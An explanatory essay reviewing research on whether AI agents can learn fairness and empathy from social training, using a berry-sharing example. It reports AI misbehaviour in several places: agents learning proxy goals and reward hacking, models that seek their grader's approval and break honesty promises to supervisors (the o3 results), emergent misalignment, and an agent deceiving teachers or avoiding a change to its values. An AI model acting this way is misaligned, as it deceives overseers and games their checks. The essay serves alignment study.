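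An internal model can also be inaccurate. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained one on a twelfth of the data, the agent got stuck in loops. They also warn that an agent may learn to treat a means as an end. If a caregiver praised A each time it handed B a berry, A's internal model might reward handing over berries instead of B having enough to eat. A could then repeatedly take a berry back and hand it over again. Even an accurate internal model would preserve the caregiver's mistakes about what is fair.

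*Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* (Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues, 2026) suggests that what a teacher changes in the learner also matters. Learners searched a grid for rewards alongside an expert for ten episodes, then alone for ten more. Some raised their value estimates for whatever the expert did, and they performed just as well after the expert left. Others only favoured moves towards the expert's position. Among these, learners that could plan ahead kept improving, but the performance of those that could not collapsed to below that of similar agents that had always learned alone.

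This is only partly encouraging for the proposal, because the grid kept rewarding what the expert had taught, whereas in the berry field, taking eight berries earns more reward as soon as the teacher leaves. Even in the grid, learners with raised estimates did worse at first when two of the rewards swapped places, because some of those estimates were now misleading.

### Learning to value another person's happiness

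People can learn to value someone else's happiness in a similar way. *Reward Association With Mental States Shapes Empathy and Prosocial Behavior* reports four online experiments that psychologists at the University of Southern California ran with 1,500 American adults. According to Wachtel's *How the Brain Learns to Care* (2025), participants watched a cartoon character go through ordinary highs and lows, such as playing with a dog or falling off a bike, and gained or lost money after each scene. The character's happiness coincided with gains for some participants and losses for others.

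Participants later saw the character in new scenes with no money involved. Those who had gained from its happiness reported more empathy for it. When choosing gift cards for it, they were more likely to pick one it would like, or to hesitate before picking another, even when pleasing it meant losing points.

This is good evidence that a value people learn through reward can outlast the reward, at least for a short time, and can affect new choices. However, the comparison group had lost money when the character was happy, so part of the difference may come from that group learning to care less. The participants also learned to care about one particular character, which could lead to the favoritism that Batson found.

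The berry field is a bad place to learn this kind of concern. When A and B divide ten berries, B is happiest when A gets least, so A would learn to associate B's happiness with its own loss. Wachtel notes that such bonds may be harder to form in competitive settings. A and B would do better to start with tasks in which both gain, such as carrying a basket too heavy for either to lift alone, and move on to dividing things later.

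Money may not be necessary. In *Connected in bad times and in good times*, women watched another person receive painful stimulation, often at first and then only rarely. They came to feel closer to that person, and still did after the pain became rare. *The social transmission of empathy relies on observational reinforcement learning* reports that people's empathy for someone in pain rises or falls as they watch how others react to it. An agent might therefore learn from others' reactions to B's distress as well as from the distress itself, and callous companions could make it more callous.

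### Those who can never repay

An agent that has only learned the price of acceptance is most dangerous to those who have no way to object. There is an argument that training among equals tends to produce agents of this kind:

1. Agents trained among equals learn reciprocity. They treat others well because the others can return favors or retaliate.
2. Reciprocity gives them no reason to treat someone well who can do neither.
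3. They will meet others who can do neither, such as infants and animals. If AI becomes far more capable than people, humanity could be in the same position.
4. Therefore, unless their training includes parties that can never repay, their good behavior will fail when people need it most.

Premise 1 holds for agents rewarded only for their own payoff, like the proposers in the ultimatum game, but not for all agents trained among equals. Hughes and colleagues' guilty agents sent apples to another agent although they gained nothing by it, because guilt was part of their reward.

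Agents can also learn to give by imitating people. ScienceBlog describes agents that learned altruism from data on how people played a game and then, without further training, donated money to another agent in need. Agents that had learned from Latino participants donated more often than those that had learned from white participants.

Premise 2 doesn't account for onlookers. A may share with a helpless B because C is watching and will later decide whether to trade with A. This is called indirect reciprocity, and it can protect B whenever someone A depends on is likely to find out how A treated B, but not when nobody is watching.

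Reciprocity only partly explains the offers people make. *Less power or powerless?* (2008) used a modified ultimatum game to vary how much power the recipient had. Offers fell as the balance of power shifted towards the person making them, as reciprocity would predict, but rose when the recipient had no power at all.

*Developing a sentence level fairness metric using word embeddings* describes a study by van Dijk and Vermunt in which players in the dictator game felt more strongly that they ought to share fairly than players in the ultimatum game did. People with complete power over someone may stop bargaining and start feeling responsible. In that case, a recipient with a little power could do worse than one with none.

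Unlike the people in these studies, an agent that cares only about its payoff would keep lowering its offers as the recipient lost power, until it offered nothing. It was never a helpless child who depended on someone's care, as they all were, and it lacks the concern for the weak that they may have been born with.

Premise 3 is clearly true of infants and most animals. For humanity it is a prediction, and people are not powerless as long as they can shut down or retrain an AI system.

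Even if all three premises are true, adding helpless partners to the training would not be enough. If A is rewarded only for berries and B never reacts, A will learn that it can take all ten without penalty, and more practice will only reinforce this. Something else has to reward A for sharing, such as a built-in sense of guilt or a caregiver who objects on B's behalf.

A caregiver could, for instance, reward A for leaving food for B when B is asleep, too ill to move or unable to speak. A's internal model might then learn that B's need was what mattered, since B could not have returned the favor in any of these cases. The model would still have to recognize need in someone very different from B, which is much harder than going from one block to five.

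## How much must be built in before experience can teach

A caregiver's praise can teach agent A to feed a sleeping B only if praise already has value for A. In Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's simulations, the designers built in that value. Without it, an agent would register a smile only as a change in pixels and "well done" only as a sound. Parents do not have to build this into a child, because most children care what their parents think of them long before they can follow an explanation.

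An innate drive is a built-in source of reward, such as hunger or pain. *Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) distinguishes drives from rewards and desires. A reward is a signal inside the learner. Eating cheese causes one in a hungry mouse, but the cheese itself is not a reward. A desire is a learned idea, such as a nap or world peace, that came to seem good in itself because it was active just before a reward. In Byrnes's view, a desire lasts only while it keeps predicting reward. If he is right, a good upbringing may do very little for a mind that has no human social drives.

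### Raising an AI like a child

At a 2012 AGI conference, some designers proposed making their machines safe by raising them among people. Stuart Armstrong (2012), in *The challenges of bringing up AIs*, objected that we know how children respond to an upbringing, but not how an alien mind would. Suppose agent A leaves five berries for agent B every morning. A may want B to eat, but it may instead have learned to lie about what it wants, or to behave well only until training ends. It may also have formed the wrong categories and concluded, for example, that only agents who are standing up can be hungry, because the truth was too obvious for anyone to think of teaching it.

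Goertzel, who planned to teach OpenCog in this way, replied under the post that his confidence came from knowing OpenCog's architecture, which differs a lot from a brain's, but he admitted that he had no proof. Armstrong answered that the human teachers would still treat the machine as a person. He challenged Goertzel to describe how the machine would come to love people without using the word "love" or a synonym. Anyone who can't do this, he argued, is relying on the machine to arrive at the human idea of love.

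Goertzel then suggested a test for OpenCog, which stores its goals as explicit objects, together with estimates of how likely each action is to serve them. Developers could read these records while the system was young and simple, then watch for signs of deception or wrong categories as it matured. The test would help most against deception. If A leaves berries to win its teacher's trust, the record might show that motive. But the goal "leave food for the hungry" would look right even if A's idea of hunger left out someone lying down, and developers would find the gap only if they thought to check. Neural networks, which most researchers now use, do not store their goals as labeled objects.

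*Can't we just train it to act like a human?* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) puts the objection more strongly. Children respond to kindness and scolding as they do because of how human brains work. Some children grow up kind and others cruel, but the human brain is predisposed towards both. An AI has a different architecture, so the same treatment would affect it differently. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Soviet Union's failure to create a perfectly selfless New Soviet Man as evidence that upbringing has limits.

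The Soviet example suggests that education cannot remove the drives people have. The question for the proposal is whether education can work on a learner that lacks them, and psychopathy is better evidence about that. As a commenter on Armstrong's post pointed out, psychopaths share nearly all of a typical person's brain architecture, yet an ordinary upbringing does not reliably give them ordinary values. In a comment on *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, Byrnes attributes this mostly to weak rewards from sympathy and approval. If so, a fairly small difference in drives can prevent a normal childhood from instilling ordinary values. That is a strong reason to think drives matter, but it does not show that designers cannot supply them.

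### Training against architecture

In *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, Viteri argues that for a capable enough AI, the training data and procedure matter more than the hardware and the learning algorithm. The main argument is that few kinds of mind work well. For example, accurate image-recognition networks tend to develop the same internal parts, such as curve detectors. Values are made of concepts (a machine that wants paperclips needs a concept of a paperclip), so Viteri expects competence to push different minds towards similar values too.

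Viteri imagines that octopuses invent the type of neural network behind today's language models. They would first need computers, chip factories and global supply chains, so they would have had to learn to cooperate in enormous groups. Viteri thinks their values would be reasonably human by then.

Viteri admits that a civilization devoted to paperclips might also be well coordinated, and that the link between cooperation and human values needs more argument. The pressure to cooperate may also come too late, since Viteri expects AI to become smart before it becomes wise, and thinks it might one day regret having killed people in its teenage years. This pressure also leads at best to reciprocity, because octopuses have to cooperate with whoever runs the chip factories but not with those who have nothing to offer. Reciprocity would give A no reason to feed a helpless B.

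In the comments, Byrnes asked what would happen if a loving family raised a rock, and Viteri objected that a rock is not an AI. Byrnes then gave the example of a program that wanders around the house until it finds a chessboard and spends the next ten years playing against itself. The program would learn only chess, however loving the family was. A learner gets nothing from its environment until something turns events into rewards or errors, and in a child much of that process is internal. Most children, for example, play together because they want to.

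Viteri agreed that the programmer has to build something in, but thought that a little would be enough. In one sketch, a language model predicts what it will observe next, acts, and learns from its mistaken predictions. Viteri expected such a model to make its surroundings more predictable, and to find it useful to play with other models in the same surroundings. Byrnes replied that the simplest way to make observations predictable is to break one's sensors. He also doubted that prediction would give a model any needs. He thought it would say "I'm hungry" when a person would say so, and would learn to ignore an internal hunger signal that did not help it predict what it saw and heard.

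Byrnes is right that an upbringing can teach an agent only if something is already built in, and Viteri largely concedes this. They still disagree about how much a designer has to add. Even the simple guilt penalty in the berry field needed a program to count B's berries.

### A learning part and a steering part

For several years, Byrnes has tried to work out what evolution built into people. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024) divides the brain into a learning part and a steering part. The learning part, which includes the cortex, starts out more or less random and acquires everything a person knows. Genes specify the steering part, which is mostly the hypothalamus and brainstem and contains the innate drives.

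The steering part cannot easily use what the learning part has learned. Byrnes compares that knowledge to a huge list of unlabeled entries, such as "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823". Genes cannot specify that a person should enjoy pattern 387294, because they contain no information about which pattern will come to mean that a friend is happy. A's designer has the same problem. Reward code written before training can count berries, but it cannot refer to A's idea that B is disappointed, because that idea does not exist yet and could form anywhere in the network.

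Byrnes thinks the brain starts with crude detectors. The brainstem reacts to things that scuttle like spiders, and when it detects a face, a voice or the way a person walks, it turns on a signal that means roughly "another person". Other circuits learn which thoughts go with these reactions, so the signal also comes on when we only think about a friend.

The brain then has to find out how the friend feels. Each of us has circuits that have learned, from our own experience, which thoughts go with feeling good or bad. Byrnes suggests that when the "another person" signal comes on, our attention leaves our own body for a fraction of a second. If those circuits detect a feeling at that moment, it is probably the one we attribute to the other person. The steering part can then turn it into a reward. Byrnes explains this in words and diagrams, but a simplified formula would be

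reward = importance × friendliness × how the other person seems to feel

Friendliness is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy. Importance is how much seems to be at stake in dealing with that person. Suppose B's disappointment counts as −4 and B is moderately important to A (0.5). A then gets a reward of −2 if it sees B as a friend (+1), or +2 if it sees B as an enemy (−1).

This reward depends on what A believes about B. *Social drives 1* explains why that matters with the example of a spider. If our fear depended only on seeing the spider, we would learn to feel better by closing our eyes. Similarly, an agent penalized only when it sees that B is upset can learn to look away. If the penalty comes from believing that B is upset, looking away after taking the berries does not remove it.

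Byrnes acknowledges that his theory is speculative. He is certain about the two parts of the brain and the crude detectors, but he calls his account of compassion oversimplified at best and can only guess where in the brain the relevant neurons are. He cites experiments in which rats freed other rats from restraints, but only when they felt friendly towards them. He notes that rats might simply find another rat's happy squeak rewarding, without working out how the other rat feels.

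### Sympathy and approval

According to Byrnes, this circuit gives people a sympathy drive, which makes it pleasant when a friend seems happy and unpleasant when a friend suffers. He thinks the drive motivates people to help, but also to avoid the sufferer, decide that the sufferer is fine, or come to see them as unimportant, as an enemy or as hardly a person, because these also get rid of the unpleasant feeling. If A has this drive and has taken eight berries, it could give some back, but it could also leave before B arrives or persuade itself that B is lazy.

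Sympathy can go wrong even when it leads to help. People may give others what they themselves would like, or try to make someone happy against that person's wishes. Byrnes mentions lobotomies as a historical example. Anyone who can act unhappy can also easily exploit a sympathetic agent, and the agent's sympathy may extend to things that feel nothing, such as teddy bears.

In Byrnes's account, the same circuit also produces a drive for approval. The "another person" signal is especially strong when someone makes eye contact with us or tries to get our attention. That person is usually thinking about us at the time, so we are most sensitive to other people's feelings when those feelings are about us. We therefore learn to want people to like and admire us. This predicts status-seeking as well as norm-following. The drive also gives people a reason not to look away from suffering, because they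 like to imagine that others see them as compassionate.

The theory predicts that the two drives can differ in strength. Someone who finds eye contact overwhelming may avoid it, and so develop ordinary compassion but a weak wish for admiration. Byrnes thinks this is true of many autistic people. This agrees with Kennett's account of autism, but Byrnes devised the explanation to fit a pattern he already knew about, so the agreement is only weak evidence for it.

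Neither drive is a desire for fairness. Sympathy would make A want B to be happy, which can conflict with fairness, as it did for Batson's volunteers. Wanting approval would lead A to divide berries as the people it admires do. A might come to take pride in equal shares if they split things equally, or in grabbing if they admired whoever grabbed the most. On this account, A would have to learn fairness from those around it, and the drives would only give it a reason to learn.

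### Whether these drives would make an AI safe

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026) considers giving both drives to a powerful AI that learns as the brain does and so far cares only about its reward. No such AI exists yet. Byrnes would leave out spite, perhaps by never letting friendliness fall below zero. But he worries that an AI lacking a human emotion might misread it in people.

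He expects an AI with only sympathy to be a disaster. If it wanted only for people to feel good, it might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips. A desire for approval would help counter this, because people who want approval come to take pride in being honest and in respecting what others want.

But that pride might depend on a chance of getting caught. Byrnes debates this in a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. When he is tempted to lie, he imagines someone catching him and feels ashamed. The pessimist says that an AI powerful enough never to get caught would have no such scene to imagine. The optimist replies that Byrnes minds lying even when the other person would not care, and is happy to annoy people by disagreeing with them when he is confident that he is right. People can also care how they would look to Jesus or a cartoon character, even though neither would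 expose them. Byrnes concludes that good motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only in certain kinds of setup.

Another danger is that sympathy gradually overwhelms everything else. An AI might follow society's norms at every step while slowly shifting them towards drugged bliss. Byrnes thinks some strength of sympathy must have an effect without being overwhelming, but nobody knows what it is.

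Byrnes is also unsure how to make an AI proud of the right things. Suppose it wants approval from someone called Hugh. Hugh may approve of honesty, but the only thing common to all the moments when he approves is his approval. Byrnes therefore expects an AI to learn to seem honest more easily than to be honest. The same problem would arise if a teacher praised A for sharing, because A would see the teacher pleased every time, whether or not A had really shared fairly.

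Byrnes is more hopeful about pride that grows out of something the learner already enjoys. A man who loves wine may come to admire other wine lovers, then take pride in being one. Byrnes hopes an AI with a built-in dislike of confusion could similarly come to take pride in honesty and clarity. For fairness, the starting point might be a dislike of unequal shares, like the one Hughes and colleagues gave their agents. A could then come to admire others who share and take pride in sharing. No one has tested this, and an A that started out disliking inequality might never learn when an unequal division is fair.

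Another difficulty is deciding how long the AI should keep learning from approval. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's agents stopped learning from it when the caregiver left. Byrnes points out that if an AI keeps learning from approval, it will eventually reach situations where approval no longer matches what is good. If it stops, its old lessons may lose their meaning as its understanding of the world changes. He leans towards letting it keep learning.

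His favorite plan is to build an AI that loves finding out the truth and telling people about it, and to have it help decide what to do about more powerful AI. He writes, "I hate it and expect it to fail", though every alternative looks worse to him. His pessimism is only partly about the drives. He also worries that people would ignore good advice from such an AI, regardless of what motivated it.

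### Connecting what an agent knows to what it wants

Cannell (2022), in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, also borrows from the brain, but relies more on what agents learn anyway. The design has four steps:

1. An agent starts out selfish. It explores because it is curious and because it wants empowerment, which is roughly the ability to affect what happens to it.
2. It grows up among other agents. To predict what they will do, it has to learn what they want, so it acquires a model of their aims without anyone teaching it.
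3. A crude built-in detector helps to locate that model inside the agent and connect it to the agent's own motivation.
4. By the end of its development, the agent pursues other agents' aims in place of its selfish ones.

The third step is to locate A's model of B's aims, which could form anywhere among billions of artificial neurons, after an unknown amount of experience. The steering part of the brain faces the same problem. Cannell proposes giving A a simple circuit, the proxy, that responds in roughly the right situations, then looking for a learned part of the network that is active at the same times. Cannell calls this correlation-guided proxy matching and suspects that evolution used it to connect instincts to learned concepts. The matching has to happen during a critical period. Newly hatched geese can become attached to a person if they see one first, an error that such a system could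 be expected to make.

Suppose A's detector responds to crying, and B cries on eight of twenty mornings. One learned part of A's network is active when B is short of food, which happens on seven of the crying mornings and one other. Another part is active when it rains, which happens on three of the crying mornings and five others. The first part matches the crying much better, so A connects that part to its motivation. A can then respond to B's hunger even on a morning when B is too ill to cry.

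But A may also have a part that represents B looking upset. That part would be active on exactly the eight mornings, so it would match the detector better than hunger does. A would then care about how B looked rather than whether B had eaten. A crude detector responds to appearances, so the concepts that match it best are likely to be about appearances.

Cannell's account offers a partial answer. The match happens early, while the learned concept is still simple, and the agent benefits as the concept improves. This works if A's early idea of an upset B develops into an idea of how B is really doing. If A instead learns that looks can mislead and forms one idea of how B looks and another of how B is really doing, the method does not determine which one A will care about.

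Cannell suggests a shortcut for machines that evolution did not have. Developers could train a first group of agents, use debugging tools to find the part that represents others' aims, and give later agents a reduced copy as their detector. This looks more promising because developers could test, before using the copy, whether it responded to B's hunger or only to B's face.

Cannell's agents would respond to what others want, whereas Byrnes thinks that human social drives can respond directly only to what others seem to feel. Suppose a trader sells someone a jar with a hidden crack. The buyer is happy at first, so an agent that responded only to feelings would have to anticipate the buyer's later disappointment to see anything wrong. An agent that tracked the buyer's aims would notice at once that the buyer wanted a sound jar. Tracking aims is therefore an advantage for teaching fairness,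 because people can be cheated without knowing it.

Still, a successful match would make A altruistic rather than fair. Cannell would have A pursue a carefully weighted average of what others want, which could leave someone with nothing, as a similar goal did in Cleanup. Cannell also admits that the change from selfishness to altruism is hard to balance. A selfish agent clever enough to model everyone around it might foresee the change and try to avoid it.

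### Whether empathy comes free

Designers would not need any of this machinery if agents became empathetic simply by learning. Beren Millidge's 2023 theory of learned reward models predicts this for mammals. The full argument has four steps:

1. No animal can experience every situation, so its brain learns to predict how rewarding new ones will be.
2. The brain represents similar situations in similar ways, and "I am eating" is similar to "B is eating".
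3. A system that generalizes smoothly makes similar predictions about similar situations.
4. The brain will therefore find it somewhat rewarding when B eats, even if all its innate drives are selfish.

In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes accepts that brains learn to predict reward, but denies that the resemblance between one's own situation and someone else's produces lasting empathy. Tofu and feta look alike, yet plenty of people like only one of them. The difference between eating tofu and having a friend eat it matters even more to a person, because only the tofu they eat themselves fills them up. A brain has to distinguish the two situations to make sense of the world, and once it does, it can learn that only one brings a reward.

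A small example shows both effects. Suppose A predicts reward by adding two numbers, one for eating in general and one for who is eating. A's own meals bring it a reward of 1. If A has only ever seen itself eat, it might learn 0.5 for eating and 0.5 for "me", with "B" still at 0. The first time it sees B eat, it predicts a reward of 0.5, which is the empathy Millidge describes. But B's meals bring A no reward, so with more experience the numbers settle at 1/3 for eating, 2/3 for "me" and −1/3 for "B", and A predicts 1 for its own meals and 0 for B's.

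Byrnes accepts that a baby who likes hugs might briefly enjoy seeing someone else get one. He also thinks the overlap between "I am happy" and "Ahmed is happy" is permanent, and that evolution may have used it to build real social drives. He only denies that the overlap is enough to make anyone care.

One commenter replied that in very social species, the welfare of others often predicts one's own. A young animal eats better when its mother is healthy, so experience would not correct its concern for her. Byrnes answered that people drop habits that no longer serve them. He was not allowed to drive as a child, but he started without a second thought once he was old enough. Concern may not fade so easily, because in the gift-card experiments, people's concern for the cartoon character continued after the money stopped, though a childhood habit of concern would have to last for decades.

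Another commenter suggested that we predict other people by simulating them, and that the simulated feelings become our own. But someone else described imagining an opponent's dismay after a late comeback in a strategy game, and smiling at it. Accurately simulating someone's feelings can evidently produce the opposite feeling in us.

Byrnes has the stronger argument about agents that keep learning from their own rewards. If a mechanism protects empathy from correction, as Millidge seems to have suggested in reply, then the empathy depends on that built-in mechanism. However, designers can prevent the correction, as Mohamed and colleagues did, or stop all learning when training ends, which would preserve any empathy the agent still had.

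### Starting from a language model

The agents in these arguments mostly start out knowing almost nothing. A language model already has concepts of guilt and unfairness, and researchers can locate some of its emotion concepts, as they did in Claude, so it is much easier to connect a reward to a learned idea. A designer might detect "B is being cheated" in a language model's internal activity and use it to trigger A's guilt. Byrnes leans towards a similar method for the drives he proposes. An AI would watch a lot of human behavior, and programmers would then find and label its concepts of emotions.

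A language model also often behaves as if it had social drives, because it imitates people who have them. Yudkowsky and Soares rightly reply that an AI that imitates a drunk person does not become drunk. But B would not mind if A only imitated a fair person, as long as A did so every time. The danger is that the imitation may fail under pressure, or the model may start imitating someone else.

A small amount of training can change a model's behavior well beyond the task it was trained on. Zershaaneh Qureshi describes a study in which Owain Evans and colleagues trained a GPT model on a little bad code. The model began to behave badly in ways unrelated to programming, which Evans calls emergent misalignment. Evans thinks the model was most likely playing a role. When OpenAI repeated the study, it found references to adopting a "bad boy persona" in the model's written reasoning.

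A model that has learned from human text can generalize from one kind of conduct to a whole character, so a modest number of lessons in sharing might make it fairer in general. But a few badly designed lessons could have the opposite effect. If the training world rewarded A for tricking B even occasionally, the model might take on the character of a cheat.

*From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) proposes to give language models values from the start of training instead of adding them at the end. Its plan includes rewriting the training text in the first person, presenting information as lived experience and simulating social interactions. This is close to a virtual childhood, and it might make a good character harder to remove. But Byrnes's point about hunger applies here. A model that predicts first-person stories about guilt can learn when a person in its position would feel guilty.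 Its own unfair acts would still carry no penalty unless the training also connected that knowledge to a reward.

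## Superficial proxies for fairness

Suppose A has a working sense of guilt and wants its teacher's approval, and that it has left B five of ten berries every morning for a month. A may have learned to be fair, or it may have learned a proxy such as "leave five berries", which gave the same result on all those mornings.

### Proxies, mistakes and disagreements

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes two ways an agent can fail in a new situation. In capability misgeneralization, the agent acts incompetently, as when it tries to halve the berries but miscounts a large pile. In goal misgeneralization, the agent competently pursues a goal that its designers did not intend. A does this if it has learned to keep B from complaining and so hides half the pile before B arrives. More practice would help an agent that miscounts, but it would only make A better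 at hiding berries.

A may divide berries in a way its designer did not intend because it has learned a different but defensible conception of fairness, rather than a proxy. For example, the designer may think that shares should match work, while A gives more to whoever is hungrier. A rough way to tell the two apart is to ask whether A could openly give its reason to whoever got less. B might dispute "she was hungrier than you" but could accept it, whereas B would hardly accept "you didn't know how many there were."

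Splitting berries evenly reflects a conception of fairness when someone does it because both people have an equal claim to them. An agent that only equalizes the number of berries each person gets is using a proxy, and it would meet its goal even if all of one person's berries were rotten.

The table lists the proxies that an agent in the berry field is most likely to learn. The grader is whatever assigns the reward, which could be a teacher, a program that counts berries or another AI model.

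| What A learns to do | Why it earns reward in training | When it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Make the numbers equal | Equal shares are fair in a simple field | B did most of the work or needs more |
| Keep B from complaining | Unfair shares make B angry | B expects little or doesn't know what there is to share |
| Avoid retaliation | An angry B strips the field | B is too weak to retaliate |
| Look fair to an observer | The teacher sees everything | The observer sees only part of what happened, or there is no observer |
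| Keep its own guilt low | Guilt follows harm | A can avoid finding out about the harm |
| Please the grader | The grader rewards fair shares | The grader is mistaken, absent or easy to fool |

A can follow most of these rules without knowing that it is in training. Pleasing the grader is different, because A has to think about what the grader wants. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this reward-seeking from reward-hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. If A gives B five unripe berries because the program counts them as berries, it is reward-hacking, even if it has no concept of a reward. If A considers doing this, decides that the teacher would probably notice, and hands over five ripe ones instead, it is reward-seeking but not reward-hacking, because it does exactly what the designer wanted.

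### Why reward cannot separate rules that agree

In the berry field, A's reward depends on what A does and what happens as a result. Two rules that lead to the same action in every training situation therefore earn the same reward:

if π₁(s) = π₂(s) for every training situation s, then reward from π₁ = reward from π₂

Here π₁(s) and π₂(s) are the actions that the two rules choose in situation s. The argument holds whether the reward comes from berries, praise or guilt, and however long the training lasts. It might not apply to a reward that also depended on A's internal activity, but the designer would first have to know which activity went with fairness.

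If reward favors neither rule, which one A learns may depend on which is simpler or which A was closer to at the start. *Puria's Shortform* (2026) describes a way of thinking about training in which a well-rewarded action strengthens whichever motive produced it. Suppose A starts by sharing from fear of B on 60% of mornings and from concern for B on 40%. Both motives lead A to split the berries and earn the same reward, so training does not push A from fear toward concern.

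Suppose A divides ten berries with a partner, B, who did 70% of the work. B believes there are only six berries and expects to get half. B should get seven berries if shares should match contributions, or five if they should be equal. If A only wants to avoid a complaint, it can give B three, since that is half of what B thinks is there.

What looks fair depends on who is watching. Giving B three berries looks fair if only B is watching. A stranger who can see the whole pile but did not see the picking would expect B to get five. A neighbor who watched the picking and thinks work should count would expect B to get seven.

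None of this would matter in a typical training world, where B does half the work and everyone can see the pile. The first three rows below are training mornings and the last is the new case. The last four columns show how many berries B would get under each rule.

| Berries | Work B did | Berries B thinks there are | Match contributions | Equal shares | No complaint | Look fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
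| 6 | 50% | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 50% | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 14 | 50% | 14 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 10 | 70% | 6 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 3, 5 or 7 |

The four rules in the table agree on all three training mornings, and they would agree on a million more like them. Training would at least rule out "leave five berries", because the size of the pile varies, but it would not help A choose among the four rules.

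If more mornings like the last one were added, the rules would earn different rewards, but the difference would not necessarily favor the fair rule. B's emotions depend on what B believes, so B is as content with three berries out of a supposed six as it would be with five out of ten. If A's only penalty came from B's anger, A would learn from the new mornings to give three. A would learn to give seven only if the penalty came from someone who knew how many berries there were and who had picked them. This is a serious weakness in training an agent on other agents' emotional reactions.

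A few mornings on which the rules differ may also not be enough. Suppose the rules differ on one morning in a hundred, and A loses 2 points that morning by following the wrong one. Its average loss is only 0.02 points a morning, and training that stops slightly short of the best possible average may never correct the error. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralization is possible when training only approximately maximizes average reward, but not when the objective is to minimize the agent's worst expected regret, the amount by which it falls short of the best achievable reward. On the rare morning, A's regret is the full 2 points. In simulated grid worlds, current regret-based methods resisted proxy goals better than ordinary training did, though they did not always find the policy that minimizes worst expected regret.

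### Proxies in trained machines

Langosco and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration of a learned proxy in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent could still run and jump over obstacles, but it often ignored the coin and went to the right-hand end. Throughout training, going right had earned the same reward as getting the coin. More varied training helped the agents distinguish the reward from its proxies.

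That remedy works when variety separates the proxy from the goal, as moving the coin does. Pleasing the grader is harder to separate from being fair. If the designers add a morning when B has done most of the work, and the grader rewards giving seven berries, an agent that wants to please the grader will work this out and give seven, and it can adapt to every other correction in the same way.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to detect this motive in language models by changing what a model believes about its grader and checking whether its behavior changes too. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one way of writing code and users preferred another, and in the other copy's documents these preferences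 were reversed. A model that cares about users should follow the users' preference in both cases, while a reward-seeker should follow the grader's.

The graders' and users' preferences have to conflict because a model that learned only that graders like a certain style might reasonably infer that users like it too. Højmark and colleagues conveyed the preferences through documents because a model may recognize a preference stated in its instructions as a test. In one transcript, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

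They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. When the documents set users against the company's leadership, without mentioning a grader, the results changed much less over the run. This suggests that training made the model more responsive to graders in particular.

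In another test, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest with a supervisor and breaking it to complete a task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded completing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A developer who saw only the 9% result might have concluded that the model was fairly honest.

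This is strong evidence that a model's good behavior can depend on what it infers about its grader's preferences, and that reinforcement learning can increase this dependence. The evidence comes mostly from coding tasks, where models often get clear clues about how their work is scored, and from training that wasn't designed to teach good character. Højmark and colleagues also found that training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. Lessons that accidentally reward cheating could therefore make an agent more responsive to graders' preferences in general.

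In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after a similar kind of training, and did not find it. More reinforcement learning does not always seem to produce a reward-seeker, but Olmo 3 differs from the model in the original study in too many ways to tell why.

### Whether variety favors fairness

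Varied training gets rid of narrow proxies such as "go right", but *Physics of RL*, a post about a mathematical toy model of training, proposes that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely.

This might happen because an agent gets less practice with each narrow rule as the variety of situations grows. Suppose there is enough computing power for 10,000 training episodes, divided equally among the kinds of situation. With ten kinds, the agent can practice a rule that works in only one kind for 1,000 episodes. With a thousand kinds, it can practice that rule for only ten. In both cases, it can practice a strategy that works everywhere in all 10,000 episodes.

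In the post's simulations, sufficiently varied training could make reward-seeking dominant even if the model seldom thought about reward at first. This result assumes that reward-seeking initially earns more than the alternatives on average, and that skill at it carries over to new environments at least as well as other skills do. The post describes several features of its model as unrealistic and proposes experiments to check them. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make some traits more common. Such measurements could help test the hypothesis.

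A commenter on *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic, like reward-seeking, works in many environments. Fairness could have the same advantage. An understanding of contribution, need and agreement helps with dividing berries, sharing a taxi and dealing with a broken promise, while a rule like "leave five berries" helps only with the first. Varied training could therefore favor fairness over the berry rule for the same reason it might favor reward-seeking.

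Fairness and reward-seeking would then compete. As long as the grader is always right about what is fair, fairness may be easier to learn, because an agent that wants to please the grader has to work out what is fair and also consider what the grader wants. The commenter who mentioned arithmetic also suggested that reward-seeking should not win if it still depends on learning the skills of each environment. But suppose the grader counts berries and overlooks who picked them. On every morning when B did most of the work, the agent that pleases the grader earns more than the fair one. Whether fairness wins may therefore depend less on how varied the training is than on how often the grader makes mistakes that an agent can predict.

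Some recent results are more encouraging. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) describes how OpenAI used reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios to encourage traits such as truthfulness. This training also improved the model's results on several other tests of good behavior. Samyani and Jozdien reproduced the main findings on a small open model, which improved in areas outside its training and became harder to corrupt with instructions to play a bad character. The effects were much weaker in two other models.

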